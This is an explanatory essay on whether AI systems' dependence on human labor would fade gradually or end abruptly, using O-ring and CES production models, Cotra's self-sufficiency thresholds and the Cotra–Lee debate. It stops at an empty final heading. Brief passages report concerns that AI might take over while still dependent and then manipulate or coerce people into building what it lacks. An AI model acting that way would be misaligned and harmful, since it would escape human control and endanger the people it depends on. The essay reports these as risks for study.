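# Would AI's dependence on human labor end suddenly? Weakest links and thresholds in full automation

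## What it would mean for AI to stop needing human labor

Artificial intelligence (AI) software runs on machines that people build and maintain. Technicians replace failed parts in data centers, the warehouses of computers where AI models run. People also run the power stations, the factories that make the chips, the firms that make equipment for those factories, and the mines that supply them all. If everyone stopped working, today's AI systems would stop once the power failed or the hardware wore out.

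Companies are trying to automate more and more of this work. If they eventually automate all of it, AI's dependence on people might decline gradually, with each newly automated job making machines slightly less reliant on human labor. Or the dependence might stay total until machines can do the last indispensable job, and then end more or less at once. The two cases could look alike from the outside for a long time, because machines do a growing share of the work in both.

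### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives a workable definition of the end point in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). The definition covers a population of AI systems and everything physical that keeps it going: the chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots to build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves until they hit hard physical limits, even if every human died. This is a thought experiment for finding out what would fail without people, not a prediction that they will die.

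Cotra wanted a milestone that people could not easily weaken. Artificial general intelligence, the more familiar milestone, is loosely defined. OpenAI's definition, for example, refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Cotra recalled a panel of about ten people on which seven or eight expected AI that could do everything humans can do by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra pressed some of them on the tension between these answers, they backed away from defining the AI as able to do everything humans can.

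Just to keep running, a self-sufficient population of AIs would have to direct robots to maintain the power supply, chips and buildings, and to replace them as they wear out. For a while, the AIs could add copies of themselves by making their code more efficient, so that more fit on the same hardware, but Cotra expects those savings to run out. After that, adding copies would require mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), and building new data centers and power plants. The robots would have to be manufactured too. Over longer periods, the AIs would have to find new materials when old sources ran out, and cope with the heat and pollution of their own industry or with a geomagnetic storm. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond what humans have now.

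Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense depends on deployment as well as capability. If an AI knew how to run power stations but people were still running them on the day they died, too few robots would be in place to take over, though Cotra allows that the AI might find some inventive way out. She counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate once the capability exists, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

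The physical bottlenecks may deserve more weight than that. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them for research or marketing. Even if these robots became far more capable overnight, a new factory would take six to nine months to build in China at best, and typically two years or more elsewhere. Building enough factories to make ten million humanoids a year would take roughly 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human staff and mostly set aside robots that build robots, so later waves could come faster than their figures suggest, but the first large wave would still depend on human labor.

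### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no condition, so measuring progress toward it requires a separate quantity. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) uses the share of a sector's output that would be lost if the people left. In farming, for example, tractors, weeders and other machines have raised yields so much that farmers working without them, as medieval peasants did, would probably lose well over 90% of the harvest. Yet if no human could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and the whole harvest would be lost, just as it would have been in the year 1000. Cotra holds that the same is true, and always has been, of every major sector of the economy.

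The share of output that would disappear if all human labor stopped is the *removal loss*:

removal loss = 1 − (output without human labor ÷ output with it)

At 100% the dependence on people is complete, and at 0% there is none.

The two losses in the farming example, over 90% for the machines and 100% for the people, add up to far more than the whole harvest because the machines and the people depend on each other. Production consists of tasks, which are distinct pieces of work such as steering the tractor, mending it or deciding when to sow. Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one makes up for less of the other. A farm with two identical tractors, both fully busy, loses half its plowing when either breaks down, so the two losses sum to 100%. Inputs are *complements* if each is worth more when the other is there. If a farm loses its only tractor or its only driver, no field gets plowed,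 so each loss is 100% and the sum is 200%. Machines can therefore contribute a very large share of production and still be useless on their own.

Cotra defines three thresholds in the decline of a sector's dependence on human labor. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can first produce anything in it, which brings the removal loss below 100%. Output would still collapse if the people left, but not to zero. The sector reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would. Since neither loss can exceed 100%, a sector cannot reach parity before adequacy, and even at parity humans may well be better at many of the component tasks. Cotra's older threshold for AI research, at which firing a leading company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, lies somewhat beyond parity. A sector reaches *supremacy* when output would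 rise if the people left, which makes the removal loss negative. Chess has already reached supremacy, since anyone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar does best with unaided computers.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and AI production in particular. AI research is the work of making better AI. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, chip factories, factory equipment and power plants. Self-sufficiency depends mainly on production. It is close to production adequacy, provided that the machines can sustain their output without relying on stocks that people left behind. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra places production supremacy "well past the point of barely self-sufficient AI". She expects research to reach the milestones first. She thinks the systems developed by fully automated research would learn physical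 skills from far less data than today's systems need, and automating production would then depend mostly on deploying AI in enough places and building enough robots.

Research has moved quickly since Cotra wrote that in April 2026. She guessed then that if AI agents did all the research by themselves, they would get stuck and progress would halt within weeks, though she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. In November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew on a METR investigation of Anthropic and judged that the company had apparently crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the earlier pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring AI researchers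 so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, which is close to parity for research.

Nothing comparable has happened in robotics. Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that robot progress is mostly confined to test facilities and demo videos, and that there is no robot people can try for themselves as they can ChatGPT.

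Adequacy may also be hard to notice when it arrives, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. The removal loss is a counterfactual, so a company could observe it directly only by sending all its human workers home. Cotra therefore expects an ambiguous period in which nobody is sure how replaceable the last workers are.

### A gradual decline or a sudden drop

The removal loss could fall gradually as automation spreads, or it could stay at 100% and then fall steeply. Cotra's account of farming suggests a long plateau, since a thousand years of better machinery did not change the figure. It leaves open how fast the loss would fall after that. A sector could reach adequacy and still, for decades, be able to produce only a small amount without people.

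*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that dependence would end gradually. It considers a machine-run industry in space, with Mars as the example, that at first relies on Earth for complex manufacturing, energy and capital equipment. The industry's dependence on resources that humans control is "neither binary nor permanent", and it declines as the industry becomes able to make more of what it uses. This is surely right about the volume of imports, but whether it is right about the removal loss depends on what the remaining imports are. A Martian settlement that had cut its imports from half of its parts to a twentieth would still stop working without Earth if that twentieth included its chips.

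Whether AI needs human labor matters because that need may protect people. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat humans kindly because they would depend on us for their existence. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test a version of that idea in a mathematical model. In the model, populations of AI systems grow, compete, and occasionally suffer a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, after which they need to be restored. If only humans can restore them, AI cannot drive the human population to zero. With fewer humans to make repairs, shocks shrink the AI population, which reduces the harm AI does.

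If humans stop all repairs in the model, the next shock wipes out the AIs. The chance of this happening within one human generation is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*, where *p* is the chance of a shock in a single AI generation and *M* is the number of AI generations in a human one. For example, if *p* is 2% and *M* is 100, this lower bound is about 87%. Once AIs can restore themselves and outgrow humans without help, their dependence no longer protects humans, and under some conditions the human population declines to zero. AI lineages in the model become more common by leaving more copies, without any scheming. An AI that recognized its own dependence and set out to end it would be a harder case.

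Cotra argues that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But she thinks AI systems might take over the world and hold it even while humans still did key physical jobs for them. They might then become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what was missing.

AI's dependence on human labor therefore protects people mainly against extinction. It may also give them some bargaining power, since workers could halt everything by staying home. How long this protection lasts depends on how the removal loss declines. If it fell slowly, governments and companies could in principle track the decline and adjust. If it stayed high for a long time and then dropped steeply, AI would go from needing people to not needing them in a short time, and a rising count of automated jobs would not show how close that change was.

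### The disagreement over dates

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. That means she thought AIs would probably keep going if a plague killed every human in early 2036. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expected self-sufficiency to take decades longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra published in *Asterisk* later that year, he put the chance of it happening within twenty years at under 10%, his median at fifty years, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

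Lee argues from the record of machines that work in the physical world. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the sidewalk at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are not everywhere. Lee suspects the reasons are repair costs, maintenance labor and thin margins, and as far as he can tell, no missing invention explains it. Driverless taxis have followed a similar course. He would allow ten to twenty years between the first robot with all the relevant human abilities and the hundred million or billion cheap, durable ones that could replace people, and he does not think the first one is close.

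Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because of their "brains", which are improving fast. She says their hands may also be inadequate, a question on which roboticists disagree. She expects companies to automate physical work and software in parallel, and demand for AI chips would give them a strong reason to start with chip production. She also thinks very capable AI might bypass humanoids by directing laboratory work toward tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that anyone could develop such machines quickly.

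The acceleration of AI research in 2026 supports Cotra on how fast machine cognition improves. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Lee had already said he would not be surprised if the necessary cognitive abilities existed within ten years. He accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do. But he doubts that the people would stop being needed. A specialized robot bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, so he expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. If the system needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% that the robot can't.

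## Production in which every step is essential

In Lee's example of the Chilean mine, the 1% of the job that a robot can't do matters because the other 99% is worth little without it. Economists have a standard model of this kind of production. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components but exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day.

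### Multiplying the quality of each step

Kremer considers a product that takes *n* tasks to make, with one worker on each. The quality of a task, *q*, is the percentage of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after the worker has done it. A *q* of 0.95 could mean that the worker ruins one product in twenty and does the rest perfectly, or that every product loses 5% of its value. Apart from a term for machinery, expected output is

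output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ × *nB*

where *B* is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Because the qualities multiply, small flaws compound. Ten steps at 0.99 each give 0.90 of the maximum. If one of the ten drops to 0.5, the result is 0.46, and if one drops to zero, there is no output at all.

In this model a firm can't fix a weak step by putting more people on it, just as two mediocre chefs don't add up to one good one. But Kremer lets a firm copy the whole process as often as it likes, so it can make up for a step done poorly, though not for one that can't be done. Suppose a machine-run chip plant ruined half its wafers at one step and 1% at each of the other nine. Two such plants would together produce about as much as one plant with a good technician at the weak step, at about twice the cost. If machines couldn't do the step at all, the firm would produce nothing no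 matter how many plants it built.

### How much of each task gets done

Growth economists usually work with the quantity of each task and not its quality. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, illustrate the idea of weak links with a constant-elasticity (CES) formula:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the quantity of task *i* done, and Σ sums the terms for all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. "Constant" means σ stays the same whatever the quantities are.

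When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks as its quantity grows. If every task but one becomes unlimited, all the other terms vanish and *Y* equals the quantity of the one task that is still limited. At σ = 0.5, for example, the formula for ten tasks becomes

1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + … + 1/*Y*₁₀

Ten units of each task then give one unit of output. Increasing nine of the tasks tenfold raises output to 5.3, and increasing those nine without limit raises it only to 10, the quantity of the tenth task. If the tenth task stops, its term becomes infinite and output falls to zero.

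The O-ring and CES formulas treat weakness differently, as they show when applied to ten equal tasks:

| Change | O-ring, all tasks at 0.99 | CES, σ = 0.5 | CES, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task falls by half | −50% | −9% | −6% |
| One task stops | −100% | −100% | −19% |
| The other nine improve as far as they can | +9% | +900% | no limit |

In the O-ring model, one bad step halves the value of the whole output, however well the other steps go. In the CES model with σ = 0.5, halving one task does little harm, because nine others were just as scarce. But in both models production stops if a task is left undone, so it would stop if people left and only they could do one of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ well below 1. With σ above 1, no task is essential, and losing one would at most reduce output.

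### What happens to the worker who remains

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a working paper published in January, applies Kremer's multiplication to the tasks within one person's job. Its central idea, the focus mechanism, is that when a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. For example, a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans can spend longer on diagnosis (Gans, *The Last Ten Per Cent*).

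The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out how the model works. A job has *n* tasks, and the worker has *h* hours to divide among them. An hour spent on a task adds *a* units of quality. Since the tasks are alike, the worker does best by dividing the time evenly, which gives each task a quality of *ah*/*n*. The firm can instead rent a machine for any task, at a cost *r*, and the machine delivers a fixed quality θ. After the firm automates *k* tasks, output is

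θ^*k* × (*ah*/(*n*−*k*))^(*n*−*k*)

For example, a data center technician might have four hours for four tasks: finding a fault, fetching the part, fitting it, and testing the repair. If each hour adds one unit of quality to a task and the technician spends an hour on each without machines, every task has quality 1 and output is also 1.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output if machine quality is 1 | Quality the newest machine must exceed to raise output |
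|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 4 |

At the start, a machine less than half as good as the technician can raise output, because the technician spends the freed hour on the other three tasks. When only one task is left, the technician spends all four hours on it and does it four times as well as before, so a machine has to match that quality to avoid lowering output. In this model, the last human task therefore requires the best machine, even though the task itself has not changed.

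Adoption can also come in jumps. Suppose each machine rents for 1.4 units of output. At a machine quality of 0.97, no automation is profitable. At 0.98, one machine still loses money, since it adds 1.32 units and costs 1.4. But two machines add 2.84 units and cost 2.8, so the firm goes from automating nothing to automating half the job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may need to automate tasks in bundles even when machines improve smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds similar jumps for a different reason, the order of the steps in a workflow.

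The third result is that labor income can rise while a human bottleneck remains. If machines rented for only 0.1 units each, automating two of the technician's tasks at quality 1 would leave 3.8 units for the firm and the technician to share, up from 1. Gans and Goldfarb therefore think the usual AI exposure indices, which add up the tasks AI could do, overstate how many workers it will displace. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) cites their paper as more evidence that labor's share of income is unlikely to collapse.

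These gains depend heavily on the assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. A technician given four times as long to fit a part won't fit it four times as well. Quality in Kremer's model can't exceed 1, so a worker who already performs at 0.99 has almost nothing to gain from extra time. The focus mechanism is more convincing for diagnosis or negotiation than for much of the physical work that keeps machines running.

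An essential job also doesn't have to employ many people or pay them well. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If they become ten times as productive and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one of them. Pay also depends on how many people can do the remaining work. In the model in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), workers must perform every task in an occupation, and automation raises experts' wages only until it makes their expertise unnecessary. Less skilled workers then move in and wages fall. Autor and Thompson show that the number of taxi drivers in the United States rose by 209% between 2000 and 2018 while their relative wages fell by 5%. This is consistent with navigation software opening the job to people who didn't know the streets, though every taxi still needed a driver.

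### The reward for automating what is left

In Kremer's formula, a remaining human step becomes more valuable as the other steps improve. Someone who does the tenth step perfectly instead of failing at it adds 0.91 of the maximum output if the other nine run at 0.99, but only 0.002 if they run at 0.5. The economist David Autor applied this to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes: when machines make some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. But a machine that could do the tenth step would add the same 0.91, so the gain from replacing the last human worker rises along with that worker's value.

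The technician's job shows how the two effects can work. If the rent stays at 0.1 and machines can't do one of the four tasks at all, the firm would produce nothing without the technician, so it would pay up to 3.8 units to keep one. If machines can instead do every task at quality 1, the firm could dismiss the technician, produce one unit, and have 0.6 left after rent, so the most it would pay falls to 3.2.

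If the machines then improve from quality 1 to quality 3, the most the firm would pay the technician rises to 27.1 units, because the three better machines multiply the value of the technician's work. Meanwhile, the share of output the firm would lose without the technician falls from 75% to 25%. At quality 4 the machines match the technician on the last task, and the most the firm would pay drops to 0.1, the rent of the machine it would otherwise need. Pay can therefore be high or rising while the firm's dependence on the worker falls steeply. Gans makes this point more cautiously, arguing that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is hard to predict because the worker's contribution and the firm's alternative can improve together.

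A firm also saves more by automating a worker's last task than by automating an earlier one. Imas imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. If 19 other human tasks would remain, the firm still has to employ the worker, but if none would remain, it saves the whole wage and so has a much stronger reason to spend the money. A reader replying to Imas concluded that firms might wait until only one task was left and then replace the worker overnight. Somebody else would have to automate the other 19 first, which is plausible where firms can buy general-purpose AI but less so where every machine needs its own engineering.

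Jones and Tonetti's model lacks the focus mechanism, so high pay works against workers in a simpler way, by encouraging firms to replace them. A firm uses a machine for a task as soon as the machine does at least as much per dollar of rent as a person does per dollar of wages. If workers become scarce and their wages double, the machine needs to be only half as productive as before for the firm to use it. But the firm won't use a machine that can't do the task at all, however high wages rise.

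A strong incentive doesn't guarantee full automation even where it is technically possible. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a study of computer vision, concludes that partial automation is often the economically rational outcome even in the long run. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) studies labor income as full automation approaches. The shrinking set of tasks that require people drives labor income toward collapse, while technology that makes the remaining workers more productive raises it, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Labor income could shrink toward nothing while production still relied on a few people, or hold up until automation was nearly complete.

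### Steps that people can skip or do badly

An obvious objection is that much work isn't essential. Offices keep running when people miss meetings, and factories ship products with scratches. Kremer's model partly allows for this. For example, slightly flawed garments that sell at half price have a *q* of 0.5 rather than zero.

Firms can also choose products with fewer steps. Kremer compares a farmer who scatters seeds and waits for them to grow with one who builds terraces, digs irrigation ditches and raises seedlings in a nursery. In his model, firms with less skilled workers choose the simpler methods because each extra step is another chance to ruin the product. Machines that couldn't run an advanced chip plant without people might still be able to run an older, simpler one. They would make fewer and worse chips, but production would continue.

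Substitution is also easier across a whole economy. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss this in Empiricrafting's *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast episode about Kremer's paper. They guess that O-ring reasoning deserves about 80% of the weight in explaining an individual's work but only 20 to 30% in explaining an economy. Benzell gives the example of space travel. There are now several ways to reach orbit, each with its own weak link, so a fault in one no longer grounds everyone.

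How much this helps depends on where in the economy the missing task is. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* describes an economy in which inputs along a production chain complement one another, while consumers readily swap one good for another. Someone who can't buy one kind of fruit will buy another, but a chip plant can't use extra silicon in place of electricity. AI's physical needs are mostly on the production side. Benzell himself says a chip plant needs a thousand steps to go exactly right, and gives it as a case where a firm can't get around the problem.

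The objection is strongest against treating everything people now do as essential. Jones and Tonetti distinguish a task from the procedures for doing it. Tilling the soil has always been essential to farming, but no particular method is, since farmers have done it by hand, with an ox and plow, and with a satellite-guided tractor. The number of tasks also depends partly on how the work is described. Kremer points out that a waiter's work could count as one task at a quality of 0.97, or as three (order, food and bill) at about 0.99 each.

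There are probably far fewer essential tasks than people's current duties suggest. But production still depends completely on people if there is even one essential task that machines can't do and that there is no way around. If the last people in a chip plant were inspectors, more bad chips would get through after they left. If they were the only ones who could repair the lithography machines, the plant would stop once those machines broke down.

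## Why dependence on humans could end all at once

Once robots could repair lithography machines as well as the last people in a chip plant can, the plant would stop depending on those people. Applied to everything AI needs, the same reasoning gives an argument for a sudden end to its dependence on human labor:

1. Some tasks in AI production are essential, so output is zero if they go undone.
2. Until some date, machines can't do at least one of these tasks at all.
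3. From that date on, machines can do all of them, well enough to keep output close to what it was.

If the first two premises hold, the removal loss is 100% until the date. If the third also holds, the loss is about 0% afterwards. This could happen even if AI improved gradually. If machines mastered a thousand tasks over two centuries and the last one thirty years later, the removal loss would stay at 100% until they mastered that last task, then drop to about 0%.

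Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy with this structure. Each kind of work requires an amount of computing power that is infinite until some date, when machines become able to do the work, and finite afterward. In a typical version, output at first depends on computing power multiplied by human skill, so neither produces anything alone. Once machines do all the essential work, output depends on the sum of the two, so the economy can still produce with only one of them. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the later world "we would not be missed".

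### A jump in dependence without a jump in output

A small example shows what such a change would look like. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose an economy has 100 units of machines and 1 unit of labor, and a unit of either does one unit of any task it is capable of. Machines can do a share β of the tasks, people do the rest, and σ is 0.5. Each machine task then gets 100/β units of work and each human task gets 1/(1−β). With σ at 0.5, the CES formula averages the reciprocals of these quantities, which gives

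*Y* = 1 / (β²/100 + (1−β)²/1)

| Share of tasks automated (β) | Output | Workers' share of income | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 99% | 100% |
| 90% | 55 | 55% | 100% |
| 99% | 101 | 1% | 100% |
| 100% | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Output grows enormously between 50% and 99% automation, but the removal loss stays at 100%. It then falls to zero over the last 1% of tasks, while output slips from 101 to 100. Output drops only because the formula leaves people idle at full automation. If they kept working alongside the machines, output would stay at 101 and the removal loss would be 1%.

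The last step adds no output because people have crowded into the few tasks left to them. At 99% automation, one unit of labor covers 1% of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets 100 units of work, while each machine task gets 101. The human tasks are essential, but there is no longer a shortage of labor for machines to relieve.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, prove this for a general version of the same model. If *K* is the amount of machines and *L* the amount of labor, labor stops being scarce once the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K*+*L*), which is 100/101 in the example. Above that share, output is *K*+*L* and further automation does not change it, however strongly the tasks complement one another.

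Pay also drops before the dependence ends. In the example, wages peak at about 90% automation and then fall by almost 97% by the time machines do 99% of the tasks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* finds that, near full automation, labor income and the number of jobs that people fill shrink in proportion to the share of tasks not yet automated, so neither would change suddenly when the last task was automated.

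Workers can be paid little even when the economy depends on them completely, because a wage reflects what an employer would lose if one worker left, while the removal loss is what everyone would lose if all of them did. At 99% automation, output falls by only 1% if half the workers leave, and by half if 99% of them leave. It reaches zero only when the last ones go. Such an economy needs some people, but not many. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, the coercion she worries about would be a more serious threat, but the removal loss would still be 100%.

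Output can also jump at the last step if machines are abundant enough to make the human tasks scarce again. With 10,000 units of machines in the example, automating the last 1% of tasks would roughly double output, from 5,050 to 10,000. Whether an economy would get that far out of balance depends on how investment responds as automation spreads. The removal loss falls from 100% to zero whether or not output jumps, so no one could tell from a country's output figures alone whether that fall had happened.

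### Work that growth needs and work that production needs

If σ were above 1, no task would be essential and the argument's first premise would be false. Restrepo divides work into two kinds, one more critical than the other. *Bottleneck* work must expand, or become limitlessly valuable, if the economy is to keep growing. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. *Supplementary* work, such as hospitality, crafts and literature, can stay fixed while the economy grows. Restrepo proves that if computing grows without limit and machines can eventually do any work, machines will take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work indefinitely.

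Almost all the work that meets AI's physical needs is bottleneck work, so people could still hold many jobs in hotels and theaters long after AI had stopped depending on human labor.

But a bottleneck for growth may not be essential for production. If σ were 2, a fixed supply of human maintenance would become ever more valuable as everything else expanded, so it would be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, yet the economy would still produce something without it. The argument for a sudden end requires a stronger condition, that output is zero without the task. Repairing the only source of power surely meets that condition in the long run, but many of the tasks people do in a power company don't.

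Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, assumes the stronger property directly. In that model, a job consists of complementary sub-tasks, and human work is essential until machines can do all of them, when it becomes expendable. Growiec illustrates the switch with Kodak, which had nearly 145,300 employees at its peak, and Instagram, which began with a team of fifteen. Growiec also compares the bookseller Borders, which automated its inventory and invoices, with Amazon, which in Growiec's account went on to deliver books "without any human input".

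These industries shed visible workers but still need people. Instagram relies on data center technicians, and Amazon relies on warehouse workers and drivers to deliver its books. If all human labor stopped, neither company would last long. The premise about essential tasks has to apply to the whole supply chain, so a business can automate everything its customers see without changing its removal loss.

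### When machines do the last task badly

The second premise, that machines can't do some essential task at all, is the easiest to doubt. A robot that can't repair a lithography machine as well as a technician can might still do so very slowly, with many failed attempts.

To see how much this matters, go back to the point where machines do 99% of the tasks. Suppose they can also do the last 1%, but at only a fraction *e* of normal productivity. If *e* is one hundredth, it takes a hundred machines to match one person. Suppose too that machines can move freely between tasks. If the people left, the best plan would be to give each hard task 1/√*e* times as many machines as an ordinary one. Machine-only output is then

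100 × (0.99 + 0.01/√*e*)^−2

| Machine productivity at the last 1% of tasks (person = 1) | Machines moved to those tasks | Output without people | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 100% |
| one millionth | 91% | 0.8 | 99% |
| one ten-thousandth | 50% | 25 | 75% |
| one hundredth | 9% | 84 | 17% |
| one half | 1% | 99 | 2% |

This is also an illustration, but in it dependence on people falls gradually as machines improve, rather than ending at a threshold. When machines are a millionth as good as people at the last tasks, they are doing what Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, calls "painstakingly limping along by themselves". When they are a hundredth as good, losing the people would reduce output by a sixth.

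None of this would be visible while people were still at work. In every row of the table, people keep the last tasks because a unit of labor costs about as much as a machine and does at least twice as much, and output with people is always 101. In Growiec's model, too, there is a middle range of machine productivity over which the division of labor, the division of income and total output are the same whether or not machines could do the last sub-task. An economist with perfect data on wages and production couldn't tell a removal loss of 100% from one of 17%.

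How quickly the loss falls depends on how fast machines improve at the last task. If their productivity at that task doubled every year, it would take about 13 years to rise from one millionth to one hundredth, and governments that tested machines directly could follow the decline. If a single new model raised it from zero to one hundredth, the loss would fall by 83 points at once.

The example makes favorable assumptions about machines. At one ten-thousandth, it moves half of all machines into 1% of the tasks, but an etching tool, for example, can't climb a telephone pole. If only one machine in a hundred could do the new work, output would be about 1 instead of 25. Reassigning machines also takes time, and production could stop in the meantime. Lowering σ to 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, cuts output from 25 to about 6.

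The example also leaves out wear. If 5% of the machines wore out each year and one unit of output replaced one machine, an output of 0.8 would be too low to maintain the stock. The machines would have reached adequacy but would not be self-sufficient, because production would dwindle as they wore out.

### How quickly machines go from useless to passable

The best evidence on this comes from office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade the answers of 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalog of occupations. They tested whether AI progress comes in "crashing waves", where models jump from nearly always failing at a set of tasks to nearly always succeeding, or as a "rising tide", where performance improves gradually across all tasks.

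Mertens and colleagues found mostly a rising tide, meaning gradual improvement across many tasks at once. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of answers from leading models that a manager could accept without edits rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Making a task ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate by less than seven points. On METR's software and research tasks, success falls much faster with length, and the same change would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%. With a curve that steep, a modest improvement can take models from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on a whole range of tasks. Mertens and colleagues think the difference may lie in the tasks, since METR's are more like puzzles with definite answers.

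This is evidence against a sharp threshold in text-based work, but it is weak evidence about the last task left to humans. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and they left out purely physical ones. The sample therefore excludes work at which machines started out useless.

Physical tasks may be different. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) cites the robot maker Figure's report that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behavior completed 9%. This comparison of two models doesn't show a trend over time, but it suggests that one addition to a robot's training can take it from usually failing to succeeding about half the time.

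How much a given success rate reduces dependence on humans depends on the damage a failure does. A robot that needs eleven tries to fold a towel is slow, but in the worked example a productivity of one eleventh would already cut the removal loss to about 5%. But if a robot wrecks a lithography machine on ten tries out of eleven, it is worse than no robot. The premise that machines are useless until some date is therefore most plausible for delicate work on things that are hard to replace, where a machine contributes nothing until it is reliable.

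Factory robots' performance relative to human workers varies widely. In The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026), an executive at the manufacturer UBTech says its latest humanoids are 30 to 50% as productive as humans, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a worker. It also quotes the head of Aitu, which makes garment robots, as saying they do single processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people.

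Such reports come from a stage when the removal loss is still high. In the worked example, most of the fall in that loss happens while the robot's productivity is below one hundredth, and nobody buys a robot that unproductive.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how long machine productivity at the last task would stay at zero. Cotra expects that within ten years AI systems may be general enough to attempt an unfamiliar task by studying textbooks, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error. On that view, machine productivity at the last task would seldom be exactly zero, and it would rise quickly. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten.

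In Lee's case, the people left would have excellent dexterity and general intelligence but might still be stuck without the unwritten knowledge the work requires. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating such work is profitable. Both could be right about different plants, since Cotra's reply is stronger for a leading chip factory than for an obscure supplier of one of its chemicals.

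### Whether a single date would be enough

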